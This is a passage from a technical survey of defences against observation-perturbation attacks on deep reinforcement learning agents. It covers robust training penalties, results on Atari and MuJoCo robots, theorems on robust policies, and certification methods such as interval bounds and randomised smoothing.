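For a robot's PPO policy with mean command $\mu(s)$ and fixed covariance $\Sigma$, the resulting penalty adds up, over the sampled states, the quantity that the MAD attack maximises:

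$$\mathcal R_{PPO}=\frac12\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big)^\top\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat s)-\mu(s)\big).$$

Suppose a robot has one motor, the policy's standard deviation is 0.5, and the worst alteration moves the mean command by 0.1. The KL divergence is then 0.02, so the total variation distance is at most 0.1 (the exact value is 0.08). Training minimises the usual PPO loss plus this penalty times a weight the designer chooses. The penalty sums over only the states in the sampled episodes, whereas Theorem 5 takes the maximum over all states, so a small penalty does not guarantee a small loss of reward. TRPO makes a similar compromise by limiting the average divergence instead of the largest.

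DDPG outputs a single command, so two different commands always have a total variation distance of 1, however close they are. Zhang and colleagues therefore imagined adding normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each command. For a small distance $d$ between the commands, the total variation distance is then about $d/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$. Their formula is twice as large because their proof leaves out the factor of one half, but the adjustable weight absorbs the difference. The penalty is proportional to

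$$\sum_s\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\|\pi(s)-\pi(\hat s)\|_2 .$$

For DQN, only a change in the top action matters. If $a^*(s)$ is the preferred action on the true observation, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R_{DQN}=\sum_s\max\Big\{\max_{\hat s\in B(s)}\max_{a\ne a^*(s)}\big[Q(\hat s,a)-Q(\hat s,a^*(s))\big],\,-c\Big\}.$$

With $c=1$, an action that leads by 0.4 under the worst alteration contributes −0.4 to the penalty, and training increases the lead. Once the lead reaches 1, the contribution stays at −1, so the penalty no longer affects that state.

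### Finding the worst alteration

Each penalty contains a maximum over all permitted observations, which is hard to compute for a neural network. Zhang and colleagues tried two approximations, one that searches for a bad observation and one that bounds the effect of every observation.

The search uses stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which takes gradient steps that increase the policy's reaction, adds random noise to each step, and keeps the result within the budget. As in the MAD attack, the noise moves the search away from its starting point. Ordinary PGD is enough for DQN. Either search always returns an observation that an attacker could use, but it can miss a more damaging one, and training then does not fix that weakness.

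The alternative, convex relaxation, replaces each nonlinear unit with simple limits on its output. For example, if a unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, and its input $z$ lies between −1 and 2, its output never exceeds $\tfrac23(z+1)$. Passing such limits through the network gives an upper limit on how much the policy can react to any permitted observation, and training reduces that limit. But the limit also covers reactions that no observation can cause. At $z=0$, it allows an output of 0.67, although the unit outputs zero. Training may therefore suppress useful reactions as well as dangerous ones.

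### Results for SA-PPO, SA-DDPG and SA-DQN

The table gives the average reward without an attack and under the most damaging of five attacks.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with convex relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 → 734 | 3,523 → 1,403 | 3,704 → 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 → 914 | 4,912 → 2,468 | 4,487 → 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 → 884 | 6,624 → 6,074 | 6,401 → 4,690 |

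The Humanoid policy became better and far more robust, while the Hopper policy still lost 60% of its reward under attack. Zhang and colleagues also trained at least 15 policies per task with SA-PPO and at least 15 with ordinary PPO. Most SA-PPO policies did better under attack, so the improvement does not come from one lucky run.

SA-DDPG improved the reward under attack on all five tasks. On Ant, training with SGLD raised the median policy's reward under attack from 142 to 2,007. On the inverted pendulum, training with convex relaxation preserved the full reward of 1,000 under attack, but SGLD preserved only 423.

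In Pong, SA-DQN scored 21 both without an attack and under PGD, which had made ordinary DQN lose every point. The approximations gave different results in Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road. The PGD version scored 33.9 without an attack and 23.7 under attack. The version with convex relaxation scored lower without an attack, at 30, but kept that score under the same attack.

None of the five attacks on SA-PPO used an attacker trained by reinforcement learning, and such attackers can do more damage to these policies too. When Li and colleagues trained their own SA-PPO policy on Walker2d, PA-AD cut its reward to 997. The penalty still helped, since the reward of their ordinary PPO policy fell to 336.

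### Taking the cost of a mistake into account

SA-DQN's penalty treats every change of action alike, so it trains the network not to switch between two joystick moves even when they are equally good. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which weights each possible switch by the estimated loss of reward.

RADIAL first computes a lower limit $\underline Q$ and an upper limit $\overline Q$ for each action's Q-value over all permitted observations. For the action $a$ that the agent took and every alternative $y$, the loss is

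$$\sum_y D_y\max\big(0,\ \overline Q(s,y)-\underline Q(s,a)+\tfrac12D_y\big),\qquad D_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big).$$

The second factor measures how far the two ranges overlap, plus a safety margin. Suppose "down" has a Q-value of 3 and a lower limit of 2.6. "Up" has a Q-value of 1 and an upper limit of 1.8, so it adds $2\times0.2=0.4$ to the loss. "Stay" has a Q-value of 2.9 and an upper limit of 3.3. Its range overlaps much more with that of "down", but it adds only $0.1\times0.75=0.075$ because choosing it would hardly reduce the expected return.

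The version for A3C works similarly with the network's action scores. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues changed the ratio that the algorithm clips. Ordinary PPO divides the new probability of an action by its old probability for the same observation. RADIAL-PPO replaces the new probability with the lowest it could be under attack if the action was good, and the highest if the action was bad. The loss then compares the policy's outputs at different inputs, which PPO's clipping does not do.

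On RoadRunner, under an attack five times as large as the one used in training, RADIAL-DQN scored 23,820 and SA-DQN scored 3,350. RADIAL-DQN also trained in about half the time. The evidence for RADIAL-PPO is weaker, because the only attack Oikarinen and colleagues used to test it on robots was the maximal action difference attack, which had left some undefended policies almost unharmed. Under a stronger set of attacks, the score of Li and colleagues' RADIAL-PPO policy for Walker2d fell from 2,531 to 426.

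The same experiments are only weak evidence that A3C itself gives some protection. An undefended A3C player of Pong kept its score of 21 under PGD with a budget of 3/255, while the DQN player fell to −21. But the A3C network had a different design, with pooling layers that can dampen small changes, and Oikarinen and colleagues consider this a likely reason. PGD may also have failed because it had no useful gradient to follow. Other A3C players of Pong collapsed under plain FGSM.

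WocaR, which Liang and colleagues introduced in 2022, estimates the cost of attacks over whole episodes without running an attacker. From the network's output limits, it finds the set $A_{\text{att}}(s')$ of actions that an attacker could provoke in the next state. It then trains a second critic towards the target

$$r+\gamma\min_{a'\in A_{\text{att}}(s')}Q_{\text{worst}}(s',a').$$

The policy learns to raise both this pessimistic value and the ordinary one, so it can also learn to avoid places like the narrow bridge, where one wrong step is fatal. The estimate may be too pessimistic, because loose limits can include actions that no real alteration would cause.

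*Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy* (2020) introduced SR²L, a penalty that trains a policy to make similar decisions in similar states. It can be applied to the policy or to the Q-function. In a simulated swimming task, TRPO with this penalty lost reward much more slowly than plain TRPO as random or adversarial disturbances grew. Plain TRPO already limits how far each update can change the policy, so this result is direct evidence that limiting updates does not make a policy as smooth as it could be. The penalty also made training more stable, so smoothness may help stability.

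### Whether a best robust policy exists

All these methods assume that a good policy exists, but Zhang and colleagues used their three-state example to show that "the best robust policy" may not exist.

In each state, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the next state, from 1 to 2, 2 to 3, and 3 back to 1. The agent earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1 and for staying in state 2 or 3. (The paper's list of transitions contains slips, but its calculated values fit these rules.) The attacker can show the agent any state in place of the true one. With a discount factor of 0.99, the values for each starting state under the worst attack are as follows.

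| Policy | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 34 | 33 | 33 |
| Action 2 with probability 0.5 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Action 2 with probability 0.1 | 61 | 66 | 63 |
| Action 2 with probability 0.05 | 59 | 70 | 65 |

The policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward under attack, because the attacker can make it take the wrong action in every state. The same is true of every deterministic policy that takes different actions in different states. The last five policies in the table ignore their observations, so the attacker cannot affect them.

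Zhang and colleagues drew two theorems from this example:

- Theorem 3: there is a state-adversarial MDP with a stochastic policy that no deterministic policy matches or beats in every state. The coin-toss policy earns 50 everywhere, and each deterministic policy earns less from at least one starting state.
- Theorem 4: a state-adversarial MDP does not always have a policy that is at least as good as every other policy in every state.

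Theorem 4 rules out a policy that is best from every starting state. Such a policy would have to earn 100 from states 2 and 3, as "always action 1" does, so it would have to take action 1 with certainty in both. It would also have to take action 1 whenever it saw state 1, because otherwise the attacker could show it state 1 while it was in state 2 or 3 and cause mistakes. But always taking action 1 earns nothing from state 1, where a coin toss earns 50. The last two rows show the same conflict on a smaller scale, since moving on less often helps an agent that starts in state 2 and hurts one that starts in state 1. If the designer knows where episodes start, it still makes sense to look for the policy with the highest average.

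The theorems cover policies that use only the current observation. A policy with memory might do better, and Zhang and colleagues suggested studying such policies.

### The consistency assumption

The attacker in this example is unusually powerful, because it can replace a state with one that requires the opposite action. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error*, asked what happens if it cannot. Let $B_\epsilon(s)$ contain all states within $\epsilon$ of $s$, and let $Q^*$ be the Q-function of the best ordinary policy. Their consistency assumption is that for every state $s$,

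$$\arg\max_aQ^*(\hat s,a)=\arg\max_aQ^*(s,a)\qquad\text{for all }\hat s\in B_\epsilon(s).$$

The assumption means that every observation the attacker may show has the same best action, or set of equally good best actions, as the true state. The best ordinary policy therefore still takes a best action under any attack and loses nothing. No other policy can get more reward, since a policy under attack behaves like some ordinary policy, so the best ordinary policy is also optimal under attack. In 2025, Li and colleagues turned the assumption into a restriction on the attacker, who may show only observations with the same best actions as the true state, and the proof stayed essentially the same.

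Taken literally, the assumption is very strong. Suppose the state is a number between 0 and 1, and the best action is "up" above 0.5 and "down" below it. When the state is just above 0.5, the attacker can show the agent a number just below it, so the assumption fails. It also fails whenever a series of steps of at most $\epsilon$ connects two states with different best actions, because the best action must change at one of those steps. The assumption can hold for every state only if the states form separate groups, more than $\epsilon$ apart, with the same best action throughout each group.

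Pong frames may well satisfy this condition for a budget of 1/255. Moving the ball by a single pixel changes some pixels by far more than one brightness level, so an altered frame is still closer to the original than to any frame that requires a different move. Li and colleagues show altered frames from Pong, Freeway and RoadRunner in which the best action stays the same. But a robot's position, speed and motor commands vary continuously, and the best command usually shifts a little whenever the state does. The proofs also cover only a finite set of actions.

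Li and colleagues reply that exceptions are rare, because they lie within $\epsilon$ of a tie between actions or a jump in $Q^*$. They estimate that the exceptions fill a share of the state space of order $\epsilon^d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. This would be negligible for a robot with 17 inputs, but their proof requires a finite number of ties. In a continuous space, ties typically form a boundary between regions where different actions are best. The exceptions then form a band along that boundary, and its volume shrinks only in proportion to $\epsilon$. In a unit square with the boundary down the middle, an $\epsilon$ of 0.05 makes 10% of the states exceptions. A skilled agent may also spend much of its time near such a boundary. A balanced pole, for instance, stays close to the point where the best push changes direction.

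A better defence of their conclusion is that mistakes near a tie are often cheap. Let $D$ be the largest difference in any action's $Q^*$ between a state and an observation that the attacker may show for it. Each mistake by the best ordinary policy then costs at most $2D$, and the total loss is at most

$$\frac{2D}{1-\gamma}.$$

If $D=0.01$ and the discount factor is 0.99, the policy loses at most 2 of a possible 100 points. It may not be the best robust policy, but it is close. The argument fails where a slight misreading has large consequences, as at the edge of a narrow bridge. It also fails when small losses repeat. In the three-state example $D$ is only 1, but the attacker removes a point at every step, which adds up to all 100.

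### Controlling the largest error

If the best ordinary policy is nearly robust, DQN's fragility must come from errors in its Q-values. As Li and colleagues argued, the average error can be small even when harmful observations lie close to every state. They therefore proposed controlling the largest error.

Training cannot measure the distance to $Q^*$ directly, because $Q^*$ is unknown. It measures the Bellman error instead, which is the difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target

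$$(TQ)(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb E_{s'}\big[\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\big].$$

$TQ^*$ equals $Q^*$, and applying $T$ to two Q-functions shrinks the largest difference between them by at least the factor $\gamma$. It follows that

$$\max_{s,a}|Q-Q^*|\ \le\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\max_{s,a}|TQ-Q| .$$

Li and colleagues proved that no such guarantee holds in general if training controls only an average Bellman error. Controlling the largest error does give a guarantee, but it is weak in practice. With a discount factor of 0.99, a largest Bellman error of 0.01 allows an error of up to 1 in the Q-values. The network is then guaranteed to choose the best action only where that action's Q-value exceeds every other action's by more than 2.

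Their algorithm, CAR-DQN (consistent adversarial robust DQN), approximates the largest error on each batch of stored experience by minimising

$$\sum_i\alpha_i\max_{\hat s\in B(s_i)}\Big|r_i+\gamma\max_{a'}\bar Q(s_i',a')-Q(\hat s,a_i)\Big| ,$$

where $\bar Q$ is a slowly updated copy of the network. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1 and favour the examples with the largest errors. Every altered observation gets the same target as the true one, much as an altered picture of a dog keeps its label. CAR-PPO does something similar with PPO's clipped objective. It searches for the observation that makes the objective worst and gives difficult examples more weight.

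An ablation casts some doubt on the theory behind CAR-DQN, though not on the method. With equal weights, CAR-DQN minimises the average error over examples rather than the largest error. It still scored 20.7 in Pong, 1,316 in BankHeist and 36,760 in RoadRunner under PGD, although the theory implies that it should become fragile. Weighting does help in RoadRunner, where the favoured scheme reached 48,230, but using only the worst example in each batch cut the score to 24,540. Most of the robustness therefore seems to come from searching for harmful observations around each state. If these lie close to almost every state, the search finds them even when the loss averages over states.

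The next tables compare the methods in Li and colleagues' experiments. For Atari, they show the reward without an attack and under PGD with a budget of 1/255, using output limits for every defence.

| Game | DQN | SA-DQN | RADIAL-DQN | WocaR-DQN | CAR-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.9 → 0 | 30.0 → 30.0 | 33.1 → 33.3 | 30.8 → 31.0 | 33.2 → 33.2 |
| BankHeist | 1,317 → 22 | 1,236 → 1,232 | 1,342 → 1,342 | 1,315 → 1,312 | 1,350 → 1,348 |
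| RoadRunner | 41,492 → 0 | 46,372 → 44,960 | 46,224 → 45,990 | 43,686 → 45,636 | 49,398 → 49,456 |

In Pong, all four defended players kept their score of 21. The defences hardly differ at this budget, and scores under PGD no longer distinguish them. At a budget of 5/255, RADIAL-DQN did best in RoadRunner, scoring 23,248 to CAR-DQN's 15,592, while CAR-DQN did best in BankHeist.

For the robots, the table shows the reward without an attack and under the worst of six attacks, two of which were learned. CAR-PPO used PGD to search for the worst observation.

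| Robot | PPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | WocaR-PPO | CAR-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 → 79 | 3,518 → 1,286 | 3,254 → 993 | 3,629 → 1,171 | 3,711 → 1,652 |
| Walker2d | 4,622 → 336 | 4,875 → 997 | 2,531 → 426 | 4,226 → 1,064 | 4,755 → 4,303 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 → −213 | 4,780 → 1,443 | 4,739 → 1,327 | 4,723 → 2,270 | 5,053 → 4,860 |
| Ant | 5,381 → −3,107 | 5,367 → 2,355 | 4,358 → 2,364 | 4,069 → 1,830 | 5,029 → 3,099 |

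CAR-PPO has the highest worst score on every robot, and on HalfCheetah it lost only 4% of its reward. But the results depend heavily on the weighting coefficient. On Walker2d, the coefficient used in the table gave a worst score of 4,303, while one ten times smaller gave 1,098 and one ten times larger gave 1,362, both close to WocaR's 1,064. The table shows the best of three coefficients for Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, so someone who fixed the coefficient in advance could expect a smaller advantage on these robots. The choice mattered much less on Ant.

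### Whether robustness costs clean reward

Li and colleagues conclude that policies can be made robust without losing any clean reward, and several of these results support that conclusion. SA-PPO raised the clean reward on Humanoid by a quarter, SA-DDPG with convex relaxation raised the clean reward on Walker2d from 1,870 to 4,540, and CAR-PPO matched or beat ordinary PPO on three of four robots.

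Such gains do not show that the best possible policy is robust. An undefended policy that earns less than a defended one was not the best possible, and the penalty may have helped training. Zhang and colleagues note that Humanoid, with 376 inputs, is hard to train on. The Atari comparison is also uneven, because the defended players started from a DQN player trained for 6 million steps and continued for another 4.5 million. Part of their higher clean reward may come from the extra training.

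In other results, the defences reduced the reward earned without an attack. SA-DQN lost 12% of its clean reward in Freeway, and WocaR-PPO lost 24% on Ant. On HalfCheetah, Oikarinen and colleagues' undefended PPO policy earned 5,566 without an attack, while RADIAL-PPO earned 4,724. The undefended policy also earned more under their attack when the alterations were limited to half the size used in training, so the defence helped only against larger alterations.

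Their experiments with Procgen, a set of games with computer-generated levels, suggest that a lower clean reward is not always a real loss. They trained PPO agents on 200 levels and also tested them on levels from the full range.

| Game | Training levels, PPO | Training levels, RADIAL | Full range, PPO | Full range, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fruitbot | 30.2 | 28.0 | 26.1 | 26.1 |
| CoinRun | 8.3 | 7.1 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
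| Jumper | 8.7 | 6.6 | 4.2 | 3.9 |

RADIAL lowered the reward on the training levels in all three games. On other levels, it did not reduce the reward in Fruitbot or CoinRun and reduced it only a little in Jumper, probably because the ordinary players had learned details of the training levels that were useless elsewhere. With an attack budget of 5/255, the RADIAL player of Fruitbot scored 25.8 over the full range of levels, compared with 8.5 for the ordinary player.

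Whether robustness has to reduce clean reward depends on the task and on how much the attacker can change the observations. If every permitted observation still identifies the right action, a good enough network can be robust without losing clean reward, and Atari at 1/255 seems close to this. But when the attacker can hide information the agent needs, a robust agent has to act cautiously even when nobody is attacking. In the three-state example, the policy that moves on with probability 0.1 loses more than a third of the clean reward from every state.

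A very large weight on the penalty favours a policy that ignores its observations, while a weight of zero gives ordinary training. A designer can train policies at several weights and plot each policy's clean reward against its reward under newly trained attackers to see how much robustness is gained for each point of clean reward lost.

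## Guarantees for single actions and for whole episodes

A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can do more than a stated amount of damage, whereas a test covers only the particular attacks tried. Some certificates cover a single decision and prove that the policy takes the same action for every observation an attacker could produce within the budget. Others cover a whole episode and prove that its reward, or the chance of a good reward, stays above a stated value. Designers care about the episode's reward, but a single action is much easier to certify.

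### Interval bounds through a small network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to certify an action. It replaces every number in the network with a range that contains all the values an attacker could produce, and carries the ranges forward layer by layer. A weighted sum is lowest when the inputs with positive weights are at the bottom of their ranges and those with negative weights are at the top. A ReLU unit turns negative numbers into zero, so any negative end of its range becomes zero.

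Take a network with two inputs, two ReLU units and two actions:

$$h_1=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-0.9),$$

$$Q(\text{up})=2h_1,\qquad Q(\text{down})=h_1+h_2 .$$

The table gives the ranges when the true observation is $(0.6,\,0.2)$ and the attacker can move each input by 0.05 or by 0.1.

| | No attack | Budget 0.05 | Budget 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.55 to 0.65 | 0.5 to 0.7 |
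| $x_2$ | 0.2 | 0.15 to 0.25 | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| $h_1$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| $h_2$ | 0 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| $Q(\text{up})$ | 0.8 | 0.6 to 1.0 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| $Q(\text{down})$ | 0.4 | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.7 |

With a budget of 0.05, the lowest possible value of "up" (0.6) is above the highest possible value of "down" (0.5), so no attack can change the action. With a budget of 0.1, the ranges overlap and this proof fails.

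The action is still safe, though. Both Q-values depend on $h_1$, so "up" cannot be at its lowest while "down" is at its highest. The gap between them is $Q(\text{up})-Q(\text{down})=h_1-h_2$, and bounding it directly gives at least $0.2-0.1=0.1$, which is enough to certify "up". This bound is still loose, since the smallest gap an attacker can reach is 0.2. The looseness grows with every layer of a deep network, so a failed proof is not evidence that an attack exists. Methods such as SA-DQN train the network to keep its bounds tight.

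### From certified actions to a certified episode

Zhang and colleagues measured SA-DQN's action certification rate, the share of decisions in test episodes for which the bounds prove that no permitted alteration changes the action. In Pong, with a budget of 1/255, the version trained with convex relaxation reached 100%.

A rate of 100% also guarantees the reward of the tested episodes. If the attack cannot change the first action, the attacked game reaches the same second state as the unattacked one, given the same random events. The attack cannot change the second action either, and so on to the end, so the attacked episode is identical to the recorded one. The proof doesn't extend to a new game with different random events, because that game passes through frames that nobody has checked.

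This reasoning fails at the first action that the attacker can change. Suppose the bounds certify 980 of 1,000 decisions, and the attacker can choose between two actions at each of the other 20. After one changed action, the game enters states that the recorded episode never visited, which need new bounds. If every continuation also has 20 such decisions, there are $2^{20}$ episodes to examine, more than a million. The share of certified decisions alone also does not limit the loss, since the only uncertified decision in an episode could be one that ends the game.

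*Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) makes the same objection, using Pong as an example. A proof that requires every action to stay the same fails even if an attack can change only harmless moves, made while the ball is travelling away from the agent's paddle.

### Choosing the action with the highest guaranteed value

Bounds can also guide the agent's choice of action. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) introduced CARRL, an addition to a trained DQN network. For each action, CARRL computes a lower limit on the Q-value over all the states that could have produced the current observation, and the agent takes the action with the highest lower limit. Suppose a vehicle estimates a value of 0.9 for driving on and 0.6 for slowing down, but the lower limits are 0.2 and 0.5 because another vehicle may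 be closer than it looks. An ordinary DQN agent would drive on, but one using CARRL would slow down.

In cart-pole, where the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up (at most 200), uniform noise with $\sigma=0.25$ reduced an ordinary DQN agent's reward from 199 to 141. CARRL with a budget of 0.05 scored 180 under the same noise, but most of the noise was larger than the budget, so the certificate did not cover this test.

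CARRL's proof covers the network's estimate of an action's value, not the true value. A later version of the work, *Certifiable Robustness to Adversarial State Uncertainty in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), acknowledges that a DQN network will not match $Q^*$ exactly and that the bounds should allow for the difference. Even exact values would not be enough, because $Q^*$ is the value of an action when the agent acts perfectly from the next step onwards, and the attacker is still present then.

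### Pessimism about the true state

CARRL considers every state close to the current observation, but the agent's history rules many of them out. Belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, which Sun and Zheng introduced in 2024, keeps a set $M$ of the true states that are still possible. After each observation $\hat s$, it discards the states from which the attacker could not have produced $\hat s$. After each action, it replaces the remaining states with all those they could lead to. The agent then chooses

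$$\arg\max_a\ \min_{m\in M\cap B(\hat s)}Q(m,a).$$

The original method uses the same worst-case reasoning in training to compute the targets for $Q$. In *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng (November 2026) built a variant, PB-GT, that collects its data in the same cautious way but learns ordinary Q-values. They tested each learned Q-function with the worst-case rule and with the ordinary greedy rule. The table shows rewards averaged over five training runs on a continuous grid with a gold area and two bombs.

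| Q-function | Rule at run time | No attack | Search attack | Learned attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic | worst case | 2.9 | 0.8 | −0.1 |
| Pessimistic | greedy | 4.4 | −15.4 | −15.1 |
| PB-GT | worst case | 4.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| PB-GT | greedy | 4.6 | −17.0 | −17.6 |

Nearly all the protection comes from the rule used to choose actions at run time, and results on CartPole support this. With the weights of an ordinary DQN agent and no further training, the worst-case rule kept the full score of 500 under both random noise and a random search for harmful observations. The greedy rule scored 291 and 300 respectively.

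The rule can make the agent much too cautious. On a 5 by 5 grid where the attacker could report a neighbouring cell, the ordinary agent earned 7.35 without an attack and the pessimistic agent earned −687. About 70% of the pessimistic agent's unattacked episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. On average it still considered 3.6 cells possible, and it avoided any move that would be bad from even one of them. For each of 500 training runs, Venkatesh and colleagues also took each agent's lowest result across 21 learned attackers and play without an attack. These lowest results averaged −744 for the pessimistic agent and −969 for the ordinary one, but in 268 runs the pessimistic agent's lowest result came without an attack. This grid is poor evidence of protection because the pessimistic agent already does so badly without an attack. Venkatesh and colleagues suspect that a budget of one cell is too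 large for so small a map. On Atari, Sun and Zheng had reported much smaller losses, from 21 to 19.9 in Pong and from 34 to 28.8 in Freeway.

The worst-case rule also multiplied the time per decision by 2.3 on the continuous grid, 6.8 on the small grid and 34 on CartPole. A CartPole decision still took only 1.14 milliseconds, but the rule searched just 16 points, the combinations of two values for each of the four inputs. With 28,224 pixels as inputs, the same scheme would have to search a number of points that is about 8,500 digits long.

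SA-DQN's bounds prove that an action stays the same, while CARRL's prove a minimum for the network's estimate. In the experiments of Venkatesh and colleagues, the only proven guarantee is that the set $M$ contains the true state, provided the agent knows the budget and the environment's dynamics. On CartPole and the continuous grid, their search for the minimum checks only sample points, so it can miss the worst state. The pessimistic training rule may not converge to a stable Q-function, because its update is not guaranteed to shrink errors. None of the three methods proves a minimum reward for an episode in which an action might change.

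### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives such a proof without analysing the network's internals. The agent adds fresh normally distributed noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every observation before the policy sees it. The method works for any policy, including the stochastic policies that TRPO, A3C and PPO produce, whose action probabilities nearly always shift slightly under attack.

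The one-dimensional case shows where the bound comes from. Let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that a standard normal variable is below $x$, and suppose an episode succeeds whenever the noise is below some cut-off. If it succeeds with probability $p$, the cut-off is $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(p)$. An attacker who adds $\epsilon$ to the observation moves the noisy value closer to the cut-off, and the probability of success becomes

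$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\epsilon/\sigma\big).$$

For $p=0.95$, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is 1.645, so the guaranteed probability is $\Phi(1.645-1)=0.74$ when $\epsilon/\sigma=1$. It falls to 0.36 when the ratio is 2 and to 0.09 when it is 3.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about telling two distributions apart, extends this to any number of inputs. Of all the conditions for success that hold with probability $p$, a straight cut-off like this one loses the most probability under a shift of L2 size $\epsilon$, so the bound holds however complicated the network and the game are.

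For an image classifier, the attacker makes one change and the argument is complete. In a game, the noise on one frame affects the agent's action, the attacker sees that action, and the next change can depend on it. The altered observations then no longer follow the original distribution shifted by a fixed amount. Kumar and colleagues proved that the bound survives anyway. They limit the attacker's total over the episode,

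$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_t\|\eta_t\|_2^2}\ \le\ B,$$

and let the attacker divide it among the frames in any way. They first show that an attacker gains nothing by acting at random. They then show that, for this bound, the worst case is an attacker who spends all of $B$ on a single input of the first observation. In a real game that would usually be a poor attack. But they construct a game and a policy for which it does exactly as much damage as the bound allows, so no one can improve the bound without using more information about the game. The certificate is the earlier formula with $B$ in place of $\epsilon$, and success can mean any result the tester chooses, such as a total reward of at least 15.

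Adding up these probabilities over many thresholds gives a guaranteed minimum for the average score. Suppose 95% of noisy episodes earn 20 points and the rest earn nothing. The average is 19 without an attack, and under an attack with $B=\sigma$ it is at least $0.74\times20=14.8$. In Pong and cart-pole, Kumar and colleagues certified higher averages than undefended agents earned under a practical attack.

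The tester has to estimate $p$ by playing the game, so the certificate is statistical. One standard method subtracts a margin of $\sqrt{\ln(2/\alpha)/(2m)}$ from the estimate after $m$ episodes, where $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of error. With $\alpha=0.05$ and success in all 100 episodes, the tester can claim only $p\ge0.86$, and the bound for $B=\sigma$ is 0.54. With success in all of 10,000 episodes, the bound is 0.89.

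### CROP

Wu, Li and colleagues (2021), in *CROP*, used smoothing for both kinds of guarantee. For single actions, they average the Q-values over noisy copies of the observation. If these values lie between $V_{\min}$ and $V_{\max}$, and $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the two best actions, then no change with an L2 size below

$$\frac\sigma2\left[\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_1)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)-\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\tilde Q(s,a_2)-V_{\min}}{V_{\max}-V_{\min}}\right)\right]$$

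can alter the action. More noise raises the factor in front but also brings the averaged Q-values closer together, so the best $\sigma$ depends on the task.

The certified radius depends heavily on the range of the Q-values. *Breaking the Barrier* (Sun, Gao and Weng, 2024) gives an example with averages of 3 and −3, $\sigma=0.1$ and 100 noisy copies. The radius is 0.007 if the range runs from −10 to 10, and 0.086 if it runs from −3.5 to 3.5. CROP estimates the range from a sample of states and clips the network's outputs to that estimate. If the agent acts on the clipped values, the guarantee holds whatever the true range is. Sun and colleagues object that too narrow an estimate would exaggerate the radius, but this applies only if the agent acts on the unclipped values.

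For whole episodes, CROP treats the reward as a function of all the changes together. Under its simplest bound, the average reward can fall by at most $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,B/\sigma$ times the range of possible rewards, which is about 80% of that range when $B=\sigma$. A second bound uses percentiles of the reward and is tighter. A third method certifies each action along the game, follows every alternative that the budget allows, and takes the lowest reward found. This gives an absolute minimum in a deterministic game, but the number of branches grows quickly with the budget.

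Wu and colleagues used CROP to compare nine training methods, and RADIAL had the strongest certificates in Freeway. In Pong, the certified radius rose and fell periodically, so some moments of the game are easier to attack than others.

### S-DQN and S-PPO

Smoothing protects a policy only if the policy can play well with noisy observations. When Sun and colleagues added noise with $\sigma=0.1$ to the observations of a RADIAL player of Pong, its score fell from 21 to −21 without any attacker, so a certificate for such a player is useless.

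Their own method, S-DQN, places a second network in front of the Q-network and trains it to remove the noise. At run time, the agent takes the action that the Q-network prefers for most of the noisy copies. The certified radius then depends on the shares of copies, $p_1$ and $p_2$, that favour the two leading actions:

$$\frac\sigma2\big[\Phi^{-1}(p_1)-\Phi^{-1}(p_2)\big].$$

S-DQN's radius can be calculated without estimating the range of Q-values. With shares of 95% and 5% and $\sigma=0.1$, the radius is 0.16. The version of S-DQN built on a RADIAL player had an average radius of 0.104 in Pong, 0.113 in Freeway and 0.058 in RoadRunner. Under CROP's method, the same RADIAL player had a radius of zero in all three games. This comparison puts CROP at a disadvantage, because Sun and colleagues used 100 noisy copies where CROP had used 10,000. With 100 copies, CROP's safety margins take up about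 a quarter of the range of Q-values, which is usually more than the gap between the Q-values of two joystick moves.

For robots, S-PPO trains the policy with noise and uses the median of its motor commands over noisy copies of the observation. No certificate can guarantee that a continuous command stays exactly the same, so Sun and colleagues bound how far it can move. If the attacker changes the observation by half of $\sigma$, the median command stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the commands for noisy copies of the true observation.

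They also certify a percentile of the episode's reward. The table shows the guarantees for S-DQN built on a RADIAL player and for S-PPO with the SGLD penalty at the smallest and largest budgets they tested.

| Task | Total L2 budget | Certified reward |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 0.05 to 0.25 | 20 to 18 |
| Freeway | 0.05 to 0.25 | 31 to 28 |
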